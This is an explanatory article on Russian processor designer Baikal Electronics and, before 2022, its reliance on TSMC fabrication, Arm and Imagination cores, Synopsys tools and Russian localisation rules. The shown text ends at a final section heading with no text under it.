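# Baikal Electronics' dependence on TSMC fabrication and Arm licensing before 2022

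## What was Baikal Electronics, and who does what in making a processor?

Baikal Electronics is a Moscow company that designs processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. It is fabless, meaning that it pays other companies to manufacture its chips. In the ten years after its founding in 2012, it developed three processors: Baikal-T for network and industrial equipment, Baikal-M for desktop computers and Baikal-S for servers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made all of them, according to Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help* (2025). The processors' cores came from two British firms, Arm and Imagination Technologies. TSMC cut off deliveries in early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

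Russian rules nonetheless had a category, the second-level integrated circuit, under which a chip designed in Russia and made abroad could count as a Russian product. Baikal Electronics placed all three of its processors in this category, which was set out in Government Resolution 719. The classification was commercially valuable because of planned rules on state purchasing. At a Baikal conference in November 2020, Vasily Shpak, who ran the electronics department of the industry ministry, said that state buyers would face quotas for Russian computers from the start of 2021, and that soon only machines with a Russian central processor would qualify. FIOP, the fund that published his remarks in the press release *Василий Шпак, Минпромторг* (2020), had a stake in the company's success.

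### The company and its owners

T-Platforms, a Russian supercomputer maker, spun out Baikal Electronics in January 2012. *SoC From Russia With MIPS* (Merritt, 2015) described the original aim as a range of chips for world markets. Sanctions over Ukraine, and Russia's subsequent drive to replace imports, opened a domestic market that the founders had not planned on.

Two members of the company's staff gave different founding dates in 2021. Ставцев, the head of technical marketing, gave 11 January 2012 in the presentation *Решения на микропроцессорах семейства Baikal в области импортозамещения ИКТ*. Богданов, the development director, gave 2013 in the slides *«Железо»*. They were probably counting from different events, since Ставцев said the company hired its team and began design work in 2013.

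The parent company, T-Platforms, also first ran into American export controls that year. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2013 and removed it in December. The list names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may supply specified controlled items without a licence, according to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

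State money came in through Rusnano, a state-owned group that invests in high technology. Rusnano's Fund for Infrastructure and Educational Programmes (FIOP) backed a network of "nanocentres", companies that start and finance new technology firms, and one of these, T-Nano, took a share in Baikal. FIOP's press release on a Moscow technology forum, *Группа РОСНАНО на форуме «Открытые инновации» впервые представила целый ряд новых разработок* (2019), describes Baikal as a joint venture of T-Nano and T-Platforms. A year later, the fund described Baikal as T-Nano's largest project. Published figures for the size of each stake conflict, and the fund's releases give none. The industry ministry added direct subsidies, which Baikal Electronics put at 1.1 billion roubles for Baikal-M and 1.2 billion for Baikal-S.

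Control then passed to Varton, a private Russian group, in a deal announced in October 2020 and completed in June 2021. Varton also bought a stake in CloudBEAR, a Russian designer of processor cores. According to CloudBEAR, Varton held shares in the group behind Astra Linux, a Russian operating system that runs on Baikal-M.

Baikal was small for a company that meant to replace Intel in Russian government offices. It had 81 employees in 2019. Stavtsev counted 97 in early 2021, 65 of them engineers and developers, and by the start of 2022 the company had about 130, including 70 engineers.

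Baikal was still operating after 2023, although some English-language reports say it went bankrupt that year. They confuse it with its former parent, T-Platforms, whose assets went to auction in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012* makes the same mistake, but also says Baikal grew to 200 employees by the end of 2024. In February 2026, www1.ru (2026) reported on the company's plans to produce a simple control chip, the Baikal-U.

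### From specification to finished part

Baikal could produce a server processor with 130 people because the chip industry long ago split the work among specialised firms. Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020), in *The global semiconductor value chain*, divide production into design, fabrication, and assembly and test. Intel does nearly all of this itself, while its rival AMD only designs its chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and another company, SPIL, packages. A modern chip factory costs well over $15 billion, Kleinhans and Baisakova estimate, while the main expense of a fabless company, which has no factory, is its engineers. Design needs little physical capital yet accounts for about half of the value added in the chain, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. A company in a country without modern factories can therefore enter the business by designing chips, as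 Baikal did.

Baikal-M, for example, began as a specification for an office computer processor with built-in graphics, a power draw of no more than about 35 watts, and performance near that of an Intel Core i3.

Before any design work, the engineers had to choose an instruction set architecture, the set of commands that a processor understands. This choice also affects software, because programs prepared for one instruction set do not run directly on another. Most desktop programs target x86, but only Intel, AMD and the Taiwanese firm VIA hold the rights to build x86 processors, so a newcomer in Moscow could not use it. Companies could use Arm's instruction set if they got a licence from Arm, and MIPS, which then belonged to Imagination, was available on similar terms. RISC-V, a newer alternative, is an open standard that requires no licence fee. Baikal used MIPS for its first processor and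 Arm for the next two. Богданов promoted the choice of Arm to customers by saying that 99% of smartphones use the same architecture.

An instruction set only defines the commands a processor accepts, so someone still has to design the circuits that carry them out. A chip designer can do that work or buy a finished design. An architecture licence lets a company design its own core to run the supplier's instruction set, as Apple has done with Arm's. A core licence lets a company build the supplier's finished core into its own chip, which takes far less time and far fewer engineers. Baikal-M contains eight finished Arm Cortex-A57 cores.

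A core is one kind of intellectual property (IP) block, a ready-made piece of chip design that a company licenses from its owner. Baikal-M's graphics unit, the Mali-T628, is another Arm block. A desktop processor also needs circuits that connect it to memory, disks, displays and networks, and designers commonly license these too. Baikal's engineers had to select the blocks, add their own circuits, connect everything and make sure data moved between the parts fast enough. The result is a system on a chip, which puts most of a computer's electronics on one piece of silicon.

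Baikal-M has more than two billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits, which is too many to place by hand. Engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools then turn the description into logic gates, arrange the gates on the chip's surface, route the wires between them and check the result. Much of the effort goes into simulating the chip before it is made, because a mistake found after manufacture means paying for another production run. Baikal used tools from the American company Synopsys. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged EDA and licensed cores to be small but critical parts of the supply chain.

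The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Each foundry has its own design rules, and moving a chip from TSMC to another manufacturer is only marginally easier than designing a new one (Urusov, 2023, *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*). Designers therefore commit to a foundry long before production begins.

They also commit to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers indicate newer, denser generations, though they no longer correspond to the size of any one feature of the chip. Baikal-M uses TSMC's 28 nm node. Baikal-S, at 16 nm, has more than 15 billion transistors, about seven times as many as Baikal-M.

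At the foundry, machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, they project a pattern onto the surface with light, then etch material away or deposit more. The foundry buys its machines, chemicals and blank wafers from suppliers mostly in the United States, Europe and Japan. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, which are called dies once they are cut out. A Baikal-M die measures 240 square millimetres, so a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 250, some of which always turn out defective. In December 2021, Baikal Electronics announced that it had 150,000 good Baikal-M dies (*Итоговая конференция 2021*, 2021). Making that many would have taken at least 600 wafers.

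A bare die is fragile and has no contacts that a circuit board could use, so it must be mounted in a case with electrical contacts, a step called packaging. Either the foundry or a specialist assembly and test firm does this, and the same firm usually tests the finished parts and discards the failures. Packaging and testing cost little compared with fabrication, but they can delay the delivery of chips that have already been fabricated. Baikal reported 150,000 good dies but only 8,000 delivered processors, 5,000 in October 2021 and 3,000 in December. It expected 20,000 more by the end of March 2022. Nine months earlier, Ставцев had told customers to expect a batch of 130,000 in the second half of 2021.

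*The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) lists eight kinds of company in the chip industry. Baikal was one kind, a fabless designer, and it relied on six of the other seven. It was a customer of core licensors, design-tool vendors, foundries and packaging firms, and it depended indirectly, through TSMC, on the makers of factory equipment and materials. It did not need the remaining kind, integrated manufacturers such as Intel, which design and make their own chips.

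### The three processors

The dates below come mainly from Богданов, whose slides give the fullest timeline.

| | Baikal-T | Baikal-M | Baikal-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | BE-T1000 | BE-M1000 | BE-S1000 |
| Purpose | Routers, telecoms and embedded equipment | Desktop and all-in-one PCs, small servers, industrial computers | Servers and data storage |
| Cores | 2 MIPS P5600 | 8 Arm Cortex-A57, with a Mali-T628 graphics unit | 48 Arm Cortex-A75 |
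| Process node | 28 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
| Clock speed | 1.2 GHz | 1.5 GHz | 2.0 GHz, up to 2.5 GHz |
| Power | Under 5 W | Up to 35 W | 120 W |
| First samples | 2015 | 2019 | Fourth quarter of 2021 |
| Production | From 2016 | Launched 2020, bulk deliveries from October 2021 | Planned for the second quarter of 2022; mass production never began |

In the last row, "production" means something different for each chip. TSMC began making Baikal-T in 2016, as TechPowerUp also reports. The 2020 date for Baikal-M seems to be when the chip was ordered, not when it was made, because in early 2021 Ставцев still described it as "ready for mass production", whereas he described Baikal-T as already in mass production. Baikal-S existed only as samples when the supply stopped. Russian media reported in November 2024 that about 1,000 of them had reached the country, but nobody declared where they came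 from, and Exovera could only guess.

The company's presentations give the clock speed of Baikal-S as 2, 2.2 or 2.5 GHz. *48-Core Russian Baikal-S Processor Die Shots Appear*, by AleksandarK, gives 2.0 GHz as the base speed and 2.5 GHz as a temporary boost, which explains two of the three figures.

Baikal's own test results from December 2021 only partly support its claim that the Baikal-S was the equal of Intel's Xeon Gold 6148, a server processor from 2017. The Baikal-S scored about 650,000 points to the Xeon's 455,000 on CoreMark, a test of simple general-purpose work. On Linpack, which measures the heavy arithmetic of scientific computing, it performed about 230 billion operations a second, compared with the Xeon's 1,126 billion. The claim may be fair for an office server, but not for supercomputers, which the company also named as a market.

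Baikal's sales fell far short of its plans. Богданов's slides had forecast 300,000 processors for 2022 alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Baikal had delivered 17,000 by 2019 and 85,000 by the end of 2024, all made at TSMC before 2022 and most of them Baikal-T, the oldest and simplest of the three.

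## Why did Russian designers have their processors made in Taiwan?

No factory in Russia could make a processor like Baikal-M, and Baikal's orders were far too small to justify building a factory that could. The state let Taiwanese-made processors count as Russian, subsidised their design and reserved a market for them, although it could have steered designers towards the simpler chips that Russian factories were able to make.

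### What Russian factories could make

The Soviet chip industry was already behind the West's when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the break-up left much of it outside Russia. Urusov's examples are a research institute in Kyiv, the Rodon factory in Ivano-Frankivsk and Integral in Minsk. Much of what remained in Russia stagnated or closed.

Thirty years later, most of the surviving chipmakers were still using very old technology. At an industry forum in October 2021, Nikolai Shelepin, a senior manager at NIIME, a research institute closely tied to the chipmaker Mikron, counted just over ten companies making silicon chips, according to Kovalevsky's *Новые меры поддержки, первые сквозные проекты и будущее полупроводниковых технологий в России* (2021). Most worked on 100 mm wafers with features of 3 to 6 micrometres (3,000 to 6,000 nm). Only Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, was producing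 chips on 200 mm wafers.

Mikron's finest process in regular production was 90 nm, three generations behind the 28 nm that Baikal-M needed. Each generation roughly halves the area of a circuit, so a Baikal-M made at 90 nm would cover nearly 2,000 square millimetres instead of 240. Lithography machines can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time. Mikron therefore could not have made the processor as a single die, even if customers had accepted a slower, hotter chip.

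The other candidate was Angstrem, also in Zelenograd. The United States imposed restrictions on it in 2016, which made servicing much harder, according to Urusov. Its sister company, Angstrem-T, had bought a used production line from AMD's factory in Dresden, but went bankrupt in 2019. In October 2021 the industry was still waiting for its successor, NM-Tech, to start production.

Angstrem's troubles do not explain why Baikal first went to Taiwan. Baikal already had samples of its first processor in 2015, and even without those troubles, Angstrem would have offered no process close to 28 nm. At most, the restrictions help explain why no Russian alternative appeared later.

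Shelepin blamed a lack of state money. A federal programme for electronic components ran from 2008 to 2015, and after it ended the state commissioned only one large project to develop a manufacturing process. He thought that if the work had continued, Russia could have mastered some of the nodes its designers were buying abroad. He also said that Mikron was a small factory by world standards and had to compete with every foreign foundry that Russian designers could use.

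Shelepin had an interest here, since institutes like his would do such work. But he also said that money could achieve little at this stage. The government's strategy for 2030 called for processes as fine as 5 nm, while the budget for microelectronics up to 2024 was 266 billion roubles, or about $3.7 billion at the time. He said the state could not carry out the plan in full even if it spent as much again over the following five years.

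### Too few chips to fill a factory

Baikal never published the number of wafers it bought, but the size of the die allows an estimate. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 294 dies of 240 square millimetres if none went to waste. Because the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular, some at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation allows for this:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

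Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. For Baikal-M the result is 294 − 43, or about 250. prog.world's *Inside the Russian processor Baikal M* gives a slightly larger area, 248.78 square millimetres, which includes what is left of the strips where the saw cuts. That lowers the result to about 242.

At 250 dies per wafer, Baikal's 150,000 good dies would have taken 600 wafers if every die had worked. At an assumed yield of 80%, or 200 good dies per wafer, they would have taken 750 wafers. A different yield would not change the conclusion.

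TSMC shipped the equivalent of about 14 million 300 mm wafers in 2021, so Baikal's 750 wafers were roughly half an hour of its output. In November of that year, TSMC announced a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, for 22 and 28 nm chips, with an initial cost of about $7 billion and a planned capacity of 45,000 wafers a month. At that capacity, the factory could process 750 wafers in half a day. Baikal forecast sales of 600,000 processors in 2025, which would have needed about 3,000 wafers at the same die size and yield, or two days of the factory's capacity.

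Buying from TSMC was cheap by comparison. Gustova reported in *Baikal Electronics is actively ordering chips for billion-dollar projects* that Baikal planned to spend about $11 million on at least 213,000 processors. This comes to around $50 each. The Kumamoto factory would cost more than 600 times as much as the order.

A Russian 28 nm factory would have had other customers, but the national industry was small too. One speaker at the 2021 forum put Russian chip production at about 200 billion roubles a year, or about 0.6% of the world total of $460 billion. Another estimated that Russian makers of car electronics could use more than 40 million components a year, though many of those would have been simple parts that gain nothing from 28 nm. A factory on the scale of Kumamoto would have had to win large foreign customers from TSMC.

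### How chips made in Taiwan counted as Russian

Resolution 719 sets the conditions under which industrial goods count as made in Russia. Its original text of July 2015 required carmakers, from 2017, to carry out at least eleven of twelve listed operations in Russia, including welding and painting the body.

The rules for chips were much looser. For a second-level chip, Russian companies had to design and test the product and register the rights to its layout in Russia, but a foreign factory could make it. Only first-level chips had to be made entirely in Russian factories. Milandr, a Moscow chip designer, found 22 entries in the official register in April 2020, according to its *Обзор отечественных микросхем, соответствующих 719 постановлению*. Eighteen were second-level chips, including Baikal-T and seven of Milandr's own. The four first-level chips all came from Mikron and were small security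 chips for uses such as smart cards and passports. Baikal-M received second-level status that October.

The status mattered because, from January 2021, a data storage system could count as Russian only if its central processor was a first- or second-level chip. Dzyubanenko and Belyakov (2022) pointed out in *Локализация корпусирования интегральных схем в России* that the register contained no first-level chip suitable for a modern computer. In practice, a manufacturer that wanted Russian status for its storage system therefore had to use a processor made abroad.

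Purchasing quotas gave buyers a reason to want such machines. Ставцев listed a December 2020 government resolution that set minimum shares for Russian goods in purchasing among the foundations of Baikal's market. The company did not expect to sell much without such rules. Богданов's slides list moving beyond regulated markets as a goal for 2024 or 2025.

The subsidies also grew. Under a July 2021 resolution, the state would pay up to 90% of the cost of developing components and modules, and a company developing a component had to earn at least half the subsidy back in sales. Baikal Electronics reported that the state would cover 3.8 billion roubles of the 4.3 billion budget for a laptop processor, Baikal-L, and 5.6 billion of the 6.3 billion budget for a new server processor, Baikal-S2. The company planned these chips for 12 nm and 6 nm, even further out of reach of Russian factories than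 Baikal-M.

Much of this money would have to be spent abroad. M. S. Vakshtein of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body, had helped to assess applications for the new subsidies. He told the 2021 forum that more than 70% of the cost of the most complex chips went on foreign design tools, IP blocks and manufacturing.

The government knew that it was paying for production abroad. At the same forum, less than five months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, deputy prime minister Yury Borisov said he hoped Russian designers would realise their boldest ideas at the world's leading factories within two or three years.

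The second-level category removed a reason to leave Taiwan, because a Russian designer could use the best factory it could afford and still sell to the state as a domestic producer. The policy did not cause Baikal's original choice, since the company began designing Baikal-T years before Resolution 719 existed.

### Could they have designed for Russian factories?

Russian designers could instead have designed chips that Mikron could make. These would have been slower, but no foreign government could have blocked their delivery. The orders would also have given Mikron income to invest in better processes. Shelepin maintained that Mikron's existing processes were competitive in their class.

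MCST, the Moscow company behind the Elbrus processors, needed foreign suppliers less than Baikal did because it designed its own cores and instruction set. It had one processor, the Elbrus-2SM of 2014, made in Russia at Mikron on the 90 nm process. That chip had two cores at 300 MHz, while the Elbrus-4S, made abroad at 65 nm, had four at up to 800 MHz. The later Elbrus-8S had eight at up to 1,300 MHz.

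MCST had its main products made at the same foundry as Baikal. Urusov writes that TSMC made almost all of the two companies' processors, using 28 nm technology, and TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024) also names TSMC as the manufacturer for both companies. Baikal's choice of Arm cores cannot have been the reason for going to Taiwan, since MCST went there too and did not use them.

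Mikron's 90 nm process might have been enough for a payment terminal or a simple controller, but not for an office computer that had to run a browser, a video call and an antivirus program at once, and still less for a server. Baikal-M was only about as fast as an Intel Core i3, so it had little speed to spare.

The argument for domestic nodes is much stronger for simple chips. Milandr's second-level products included controllers for household electricity meters and a general-purpose controller running at 80 MHz. Foreign factories also made these, although such chips do not need a process nearly as advanced as 28 nm, so technical limits alone are unlikely to explain the choice. Price and reliability probably mattered too. At the 2021 forum, one equipment maker complained that Russian components could take twelve months or more to arrive.

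In 2025 the industry ministry proposed tightening the rule so that chips would receive the maximum points towards Russian status only if the whole production cycle took place in Russia, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Industry and Trade Tightens Requirements for Russian Microchips*. The proposal would also require Russian photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, from 2030, and Russian photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, from 2035. Maxim Koposov, director of the computer maker Promobit, objected that Russia lacked the factories, and estimated that moving a single processor model would take two years and cost about 5 billion roubles.

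Some in the industry wanted the rules to move the other way. Lvova, Koroed and Marysaev (2025) argued in *Модернизация балльных систем как инструмент достижения технологического лидерства* that the points system did too little to reward original design. They reasoned that a company that has designed its own device can redesign it when a part becomes unavailable. This argument is good for circuit boards but weaker for processors, because moving a processor to another foundry means redoing much of the design.

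In July 2026 the Russian government cut its 2030 target for replacing imported electronics in public administration from 80% to 58.7%, CNews reported in *Госсектору добавят иностранного «железа»* (2026).

### Baikal-M orders and deliveries

Even with a foundry, Baikal had trouble getting finished processors. Published figures for its orders differ. Gustova reported an initial order of 13,000, with another 100,000 to follow by the end of the year and 100,000 more by early the next year. She gave the second quarter of 2021 as the date of the first delivery. Ставцев's figure of 130,000 is for the second half of 2021, and the different period may explain the discrepancy. Baikal's chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, later put total orders at more than 200,000, close to Gustova's total, according to www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025).

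The first 5,000 processors arrived in October 2021, about four months late. Mayersen reported in *TSMC delivers its first batch of Russian-designed Arm chips* that, according to Evdokimov, the company had started organising mass production almost two years earlier and had booked production lines on fixed terms. Mayersen added that the 28 nm node was under less strain than newer ones during the worldwide chip shortage. Evdokimov expected the whole supply chain to reach 10,000 to 15,000 processors a month from January or February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Gets First Batch of Arm-Based Homegrown SoCs*.

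Another 3,000 followed in December. TSMC had already made 150,000 good dies, and at 10,000 a month the company would have needed fifteen months to turn them into finished processors. Customers had reserved all of the December batch and the 20,000 processors due by the end of March, so weak demand did not cause the slow start.

The delay must therefore have come after fabrication, most likely in packaging. Baikal-M sits on a substrate, a small board that connects the die to the computer's circuit board. That September, Fortune (2021) reported that substrates of one widely used type had become a bottleneck for chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Issues with Chip Packaging to Affect Supply of Client Processors in 2021* reported that waiting times at packaging firms had also grown considerably. The packaging explanation is still an inference, because Evdokimov blamed the general shortage without singling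 out packaging, and slow testing could have had the same effect.

It is also unclear who packaged the chips. TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate* reports that Baikal ordered the packaging from TSMC along with the chips. TSMC may have passed the work to a specialist, since Tom's Hardware's *Half of Russian-made chips are defective* mentions other, unnamed packaging houses that stopped working with Russian companies in 2022.

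In November 2021, Baikal was trying to move processor packaging to Russia. It was running a trial at a GS Group plant in the Kaliningrad region and expected the work to cost less there than abroad, according to RUSSOFT's *Baikal Electronics to Transfer the Assembly of its Processors to Russia* (2021). Ivan Pokrovsky, who headed an association of electronics makers, said that assembly and packaging sometimes account for up to half of production cost.

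Dzyubanenko and Belyakov, who worked for the GS Group company running the trial, wrote in early 2022 that no technical obstacle prevented Russian firms from packaging chips. They wanted the state to make domestic packaging compulsory for second-level chips, which would have brought their employer business. But an industry source told the newspaper Vedomosti that more than half of the batches packaged at the Russian plant were defective, and blamed badly adjusted equipment and a lack of skilled staff. The trial ended in 2025 because there were too few dies left to package.

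## What did Baikal license from abroad, and what could each supplier withhold?

Arm supplied Baikal-M's processor cores, its graphics unit and the circuitry that connects them. Synopsys supplied interface blocks and the software Baikal's engineers used to lay out the chip. Either company could stop supplying Baikal. The damage would have depended mostly on timing, because a company with a finished layout needs far less from its licensors than one starting a new chip.

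### Processor cores from Arm and Imagination

Qualcomm, an American maker of smartphone chips, signed an architecture licence with Arm in May 2013. The licence gave Qualcomm the right to design "Architecture Compliant Cores", which it developed itself or had others develop for it, according to terms later quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware in a dispute between the two companies. Most of Arm's customers instead take its finished cores under a technology licence agreement and pay higher royalties for them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Is Arm Desperate?*.

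Baikal licensed finished core designs. In a release that appears in Design & Reuse's *Baikal Electronics Reveals Product Roadmap* (2016), the company said it had licensed the Cortex-A57 in 2014. Cortex is Arm's name for cores it designs itself.

Photographs of the chip in the die study on prog.world agree with this. They show the Cortex-A57 cores in four pairs around a CCN-504, another Arm block, which connects the cores to a shared cache and keeps their copies of data consistent. Arm also designed the Cortex-A75 cores in Baikal-S.

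Imagination designed the P5600 cores in Baikal-T. ZeptoBars' *A look inside Russian 28nm MIPS CPU* (2017) credits Baikal as the first company to put the P5600 into silicon. That took some engineering skill and a willingness to accept risk, since no earlier customer had found the core's faults, but Baikal still did not own the core.

The price, royalty rate and duration of Baikal's Arm licence are not public, but an Arm contract with another chip designer, RDA Technologies, gives an idea of the usual form. Law Insider's *Annex 1 RDA Technologies Limited Cortex-A5 UP*, dated February 2012, is attached to a general technology licence agreement. It covers one small core, the Cortex-A5, and lists the core's arithmetic extensions as separate items. If Baikal's contract had the same form, each new core needed a new annex, and Arm could decline to sign one without affecting those already signed.

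One important licence term reached the press. Citing the newspaper Kommersant, dfnc.ru's *New Challenges for Russian CPUs* reported that Baikal held licences both to design and to produce its chips up to Baikal-S, but only design licences for the chips still in development, Baikal-M2, Baikal-L and Baikal-S2. Tom's Hardware reported more narrowly that Baikal could produce Arm designs only at 16 nm. That limit is hard to believe, because TSMC had already made Baikal-M at 28 nm.

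According to Kommersant, Arm could do little about the two finished Arm chips because their cores were already in the layout and Baikal had the right to manufacture them. Arm could have withheld technical support and corrections for any faults it found later. When Britain sanctioned Baikal in 2022, Data Center Dynamics' *UK gov sanctions Russian chip companies Baikal Electronics, Mikron, and MCST* also reported that the company could keep using the IP it had already licensed.

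The next generation of chips was much more vulnerable to a supplier's refusal. Baikal could have finished designing the Baikal-L and still had no right to make it, and dfnc.ru expected TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC to refuse to manufacture an unlicensed chip. Baikal would then have had to find a foundry willing to infringe Arm's patents or switch to a different instruction set.

An architecture licence would still have left Baikal exposed to Arm, which can withdraw those licences too. Arm moved to cancel Qualcomm's in October 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Qualcomm's big win over Arm could reverberate throughout the industry*). Baikal would also have had to design a competitive core from scratch with about 70 engineers.

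By 2021 Imagination had the least to withhold. Baikal-T had been in production for five years, and Baikal's published plans included no other chip with MIPS cores.

### Design tools and interface blocks from Synopsys

In March 2015, Synopsys (2015) announced that Baikal had standardised on its tools and design flow after comparing the available products. The products it named cover nearly the whole path from first sketch to finished layout:

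| Synopsys product | Its job |
|---|---|
| Platform Architect | Simulates a rough model of the chip, so that engineers can settle the number of cores or the width of the memory connection before detailed design |
| VCS | Simulates the detailed circuit description to find errors in its behaviour |
| Verification IP | Imitates outside devices, such as a USB drive, to test how the chip responds |
| Design Compiler | Turns the circuit description into logic gates (synthesis) |
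| IC Compiler | Places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them |
| StarRC | Calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of those wires (extraction) |
| PrimeTime | Uses the results to check that every signal arrives in time at the intended clock speed |
| IC Validator | Checks the layout against the foundry's manufacturing rules |

For Baikal-M, the engineers used the Fusion Design Platform, a newer Synopsys package that combines several of these jobs. Synopsys (2020) announced in June of that year that the chip had worked at the first attempt and had reached "production volume". The claim about volume was premature, since the first bulk delivery came sixteen months later.

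Synopsys also sold Baikal ready-made circuits under the name DesignWare. The 2015 announcement mentions USB for peripherals, PCI Express for expansion cards and fast storage, SATA for disks and Ethernet for networks. Baikal-M has all four, including sixteen PCI Express lanes and two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports. It also has two memory controllers and a display output, but neither announcement names a supplier for those.

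Losing Synopsys would not have stopped production of a chip whose design was finished. The foundry works from a layout file in a standard format, which already contains the interface blocks, and needs nothing more from Synopsys.

But correcting a fault or shrinking the chip would have meant repeating much of the work in the table above. Customers usually rent design tools for a few years at a time, and the software stops working when the licence runs out. Engineers can break the copy protection, but they cannot get updates that way, and a new process node needs updated tools.

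Baikal would therefore have lost both the tools and the interface blocks it needed for a new chip on a new node. Switching vendors offered little protection because the two main rivals, Cadence and Mentor, were also headquartered in the United States, although Siemens of Germany bought Mentor in 2017.

### Why the layout fits only one foundry

Baikal's engineers described the circuit in code that did not depend on TSMC. Arm and Imagination also normally deliver their cores as code, so a designer can in principle take them to any factory. Almost every later step depends on the chosen factory's manufacturing process.

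A chip design becomes tied to a foundry during synthesis, when Design Compiler builds the circuit from a library of standard gates. Each library gives the exact size, speed and power of the gates for one process at one foundry. Baikal-M's 12 megabytes of second- and third-level cache are also specific to the process, because the memory blocks are laid out to TSMC's 28 nm rules. Another foundry's 28 nm process has different rules and different transistors.

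The interface blocks are even harder to move to another foundry. Each has a digital part, which handles the protocol, and an analogue part, which sends and receives the electrical signals. A PCI Express 3.0 lane carries eight billion bits a second, and at that speed the analogue circuit works only if its designers have tuned it to the transistors of a particular process. They have to redesign it for each new process and test it in silicon. Baikal would have had to buy a new version of each block from Synopsys or a competitor, if one existed for the new foundry.

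To move Baikal-M, the engineers could have kept the circuit description but would have had to replace the gate library, the memories and the analogue blocks. They would then have had to place and route more than two billion transistors again, repeat the timing and rule checks, pay for new photomasks and test new samples.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Koposov estimated that moving one processor model would take two years and about 5 billion roubles. dfnc.ru gives one to two years and up to 1 billion roubles for redesigning a processor around an open instruction set, which should be more work because the cores also change. The 1 billion rouble figure looks too low for a large chip, given that Baikal budgeted 4.3 billion roubles for Baikal-L.

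Unlike the licensors, TSMC could both stop production of a finished chip at once and block the next one by withholding the design rules and process data engineers need to lay it out.

Baikal may have used another intermediary in its early years. Its 2015 partner list included TSMC, the packaging company ASE and the Belgian research institute IMEC, according to Electronics360's *Russian Fabless Startup Applies Some Imagination* (2015). IMEC helps run Europractice, a European service through which small customers share test wafers at large foundries, and the article suggested that Baikal might have used Europractice.

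### The T-Platforms listing of 2013

The United States put Baikal's parent company on the Entity List on 8 March 2013, little more than a year after Baikal was founded. The listing gave Baikal an early warning of how these suppliers might behave.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2013) gives two grounds for listing T-Platforms. Export records listed the company as the final recipient of several shipments of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that were exported without the required licences. The US government also had reason to believe the company was developing computer systems for military users and producing computers for nuclear research.

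The listing covered T-Platforms' offices in Russia, Germany and Taiwan and applied to every item subject to US export rules. The department would deny any licence application by default.

T-invariant's *Sanity Check* (2024), a history of the Russian supercomputer industry, instead traces the listing to a contract to supply a supercomputer to Stony Brook University in New York. The contract may have drawn attention to the company, but the official notice does not mention it, and the unlicensed shipments are the better-documented reason.

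insideHPC (2014) reported that many manufacturers treated the listing as a complete ban and refused to sell T-Platforms even goods that the US rules did not cover. The company had to suspend purchases of components and semiconductors. In an interview quoted by T-invariant, its founder, Vsevolod Opanasenko, said that new business fell to zero within a year and that suppliers stopped communicating.

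The notice did not name Baikal Electronics, but the listing reportedly suspended a licence agreement that Baikal was planning with Arm. On 23 March, fifteen days after the listing, Baikal's ownership reportedly changed, leaving T-Platforms with 37.17% and a Rusnano fund with 62.83%. By June 2014, T-Platforms was off the list and reportedly held 75% minus one share. If both sets of figures are right, T-Platforms gave up its majority while it was on the list and regained it afterwards. That looks like an attempt to distance Baikal from its listed parent, although the motive is not on record.

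T-Platforms asked the US government to remove it from the Entity List, and the removal took effect on 31 December 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Person from the Entity List Based on a Removal Request* (2013) cites the company's cooperation and its assurances that it would obey the rules. Removal required a unanimous vote of the agencies on the committee, although a majority had been enough to add the company. Baikal reportedly signed a technology licence agreement with Arm on 20 February 2014, seven weeks after the removal. Development of Baikal-M began that year.

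Baikal chose MIPS for its first processor. The obvious explanation is that Arm was unavailable. Ministry documents that Kommersant obtained in June 2014 also suggest this, since they described a chip with Arm's Cortex-A57 cores, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Russian Government Bets on ARM to Replace Intel and AMD*, but the chip that appeared in May 2015 had MIPS cores.

Imagination Technologies' *Imagination Reports MIPS Warrior P-class CPU* (2015) gives a technical reason for the choice: Baikal wanted high performance from a small area of silicon at low power. Imagination was selling the core and had a commercial interest in this explanation, but it fits the product. Baikal-T was a 32-bit communications chip that used less than 5 watts and could run without a fan, while the Cortex-A57 was a large 64-bit core for much more powerful machines.

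The sanctions explanation also doesn't show why Arm would have refused Baikal a license when Imagination granted one. Imagination was British too, and it had bought MIPS Technologies, a Californian firm, only in February 2013, so it had at least as much reason as Arm to worry about American rules. The date of Baikal's contract with Imagination is not public, so they may have signed it after the delisting, when neither Imagination nor Arm had reason to refuse.

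Tom Hackenberg, an analyst at IHS Technology, gave Electronics360 a third explanation. He thought the choice was probably political, part of a Russian effort to stop relying on Intel's x86 architecture. That would explain why Baikal avoided x86, but Arm would have served that purpose just as well.

The listing probably explains why a communications chip came before the desktop processor, and the technical argument explains why MIPS suited that chip. Whichever reason mattered more, Baikal returned to Arm as soon as it could, making all its later processors depend on a supplier it had reportedly just lost access to for most of a year.

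### Ten steps out of eleven

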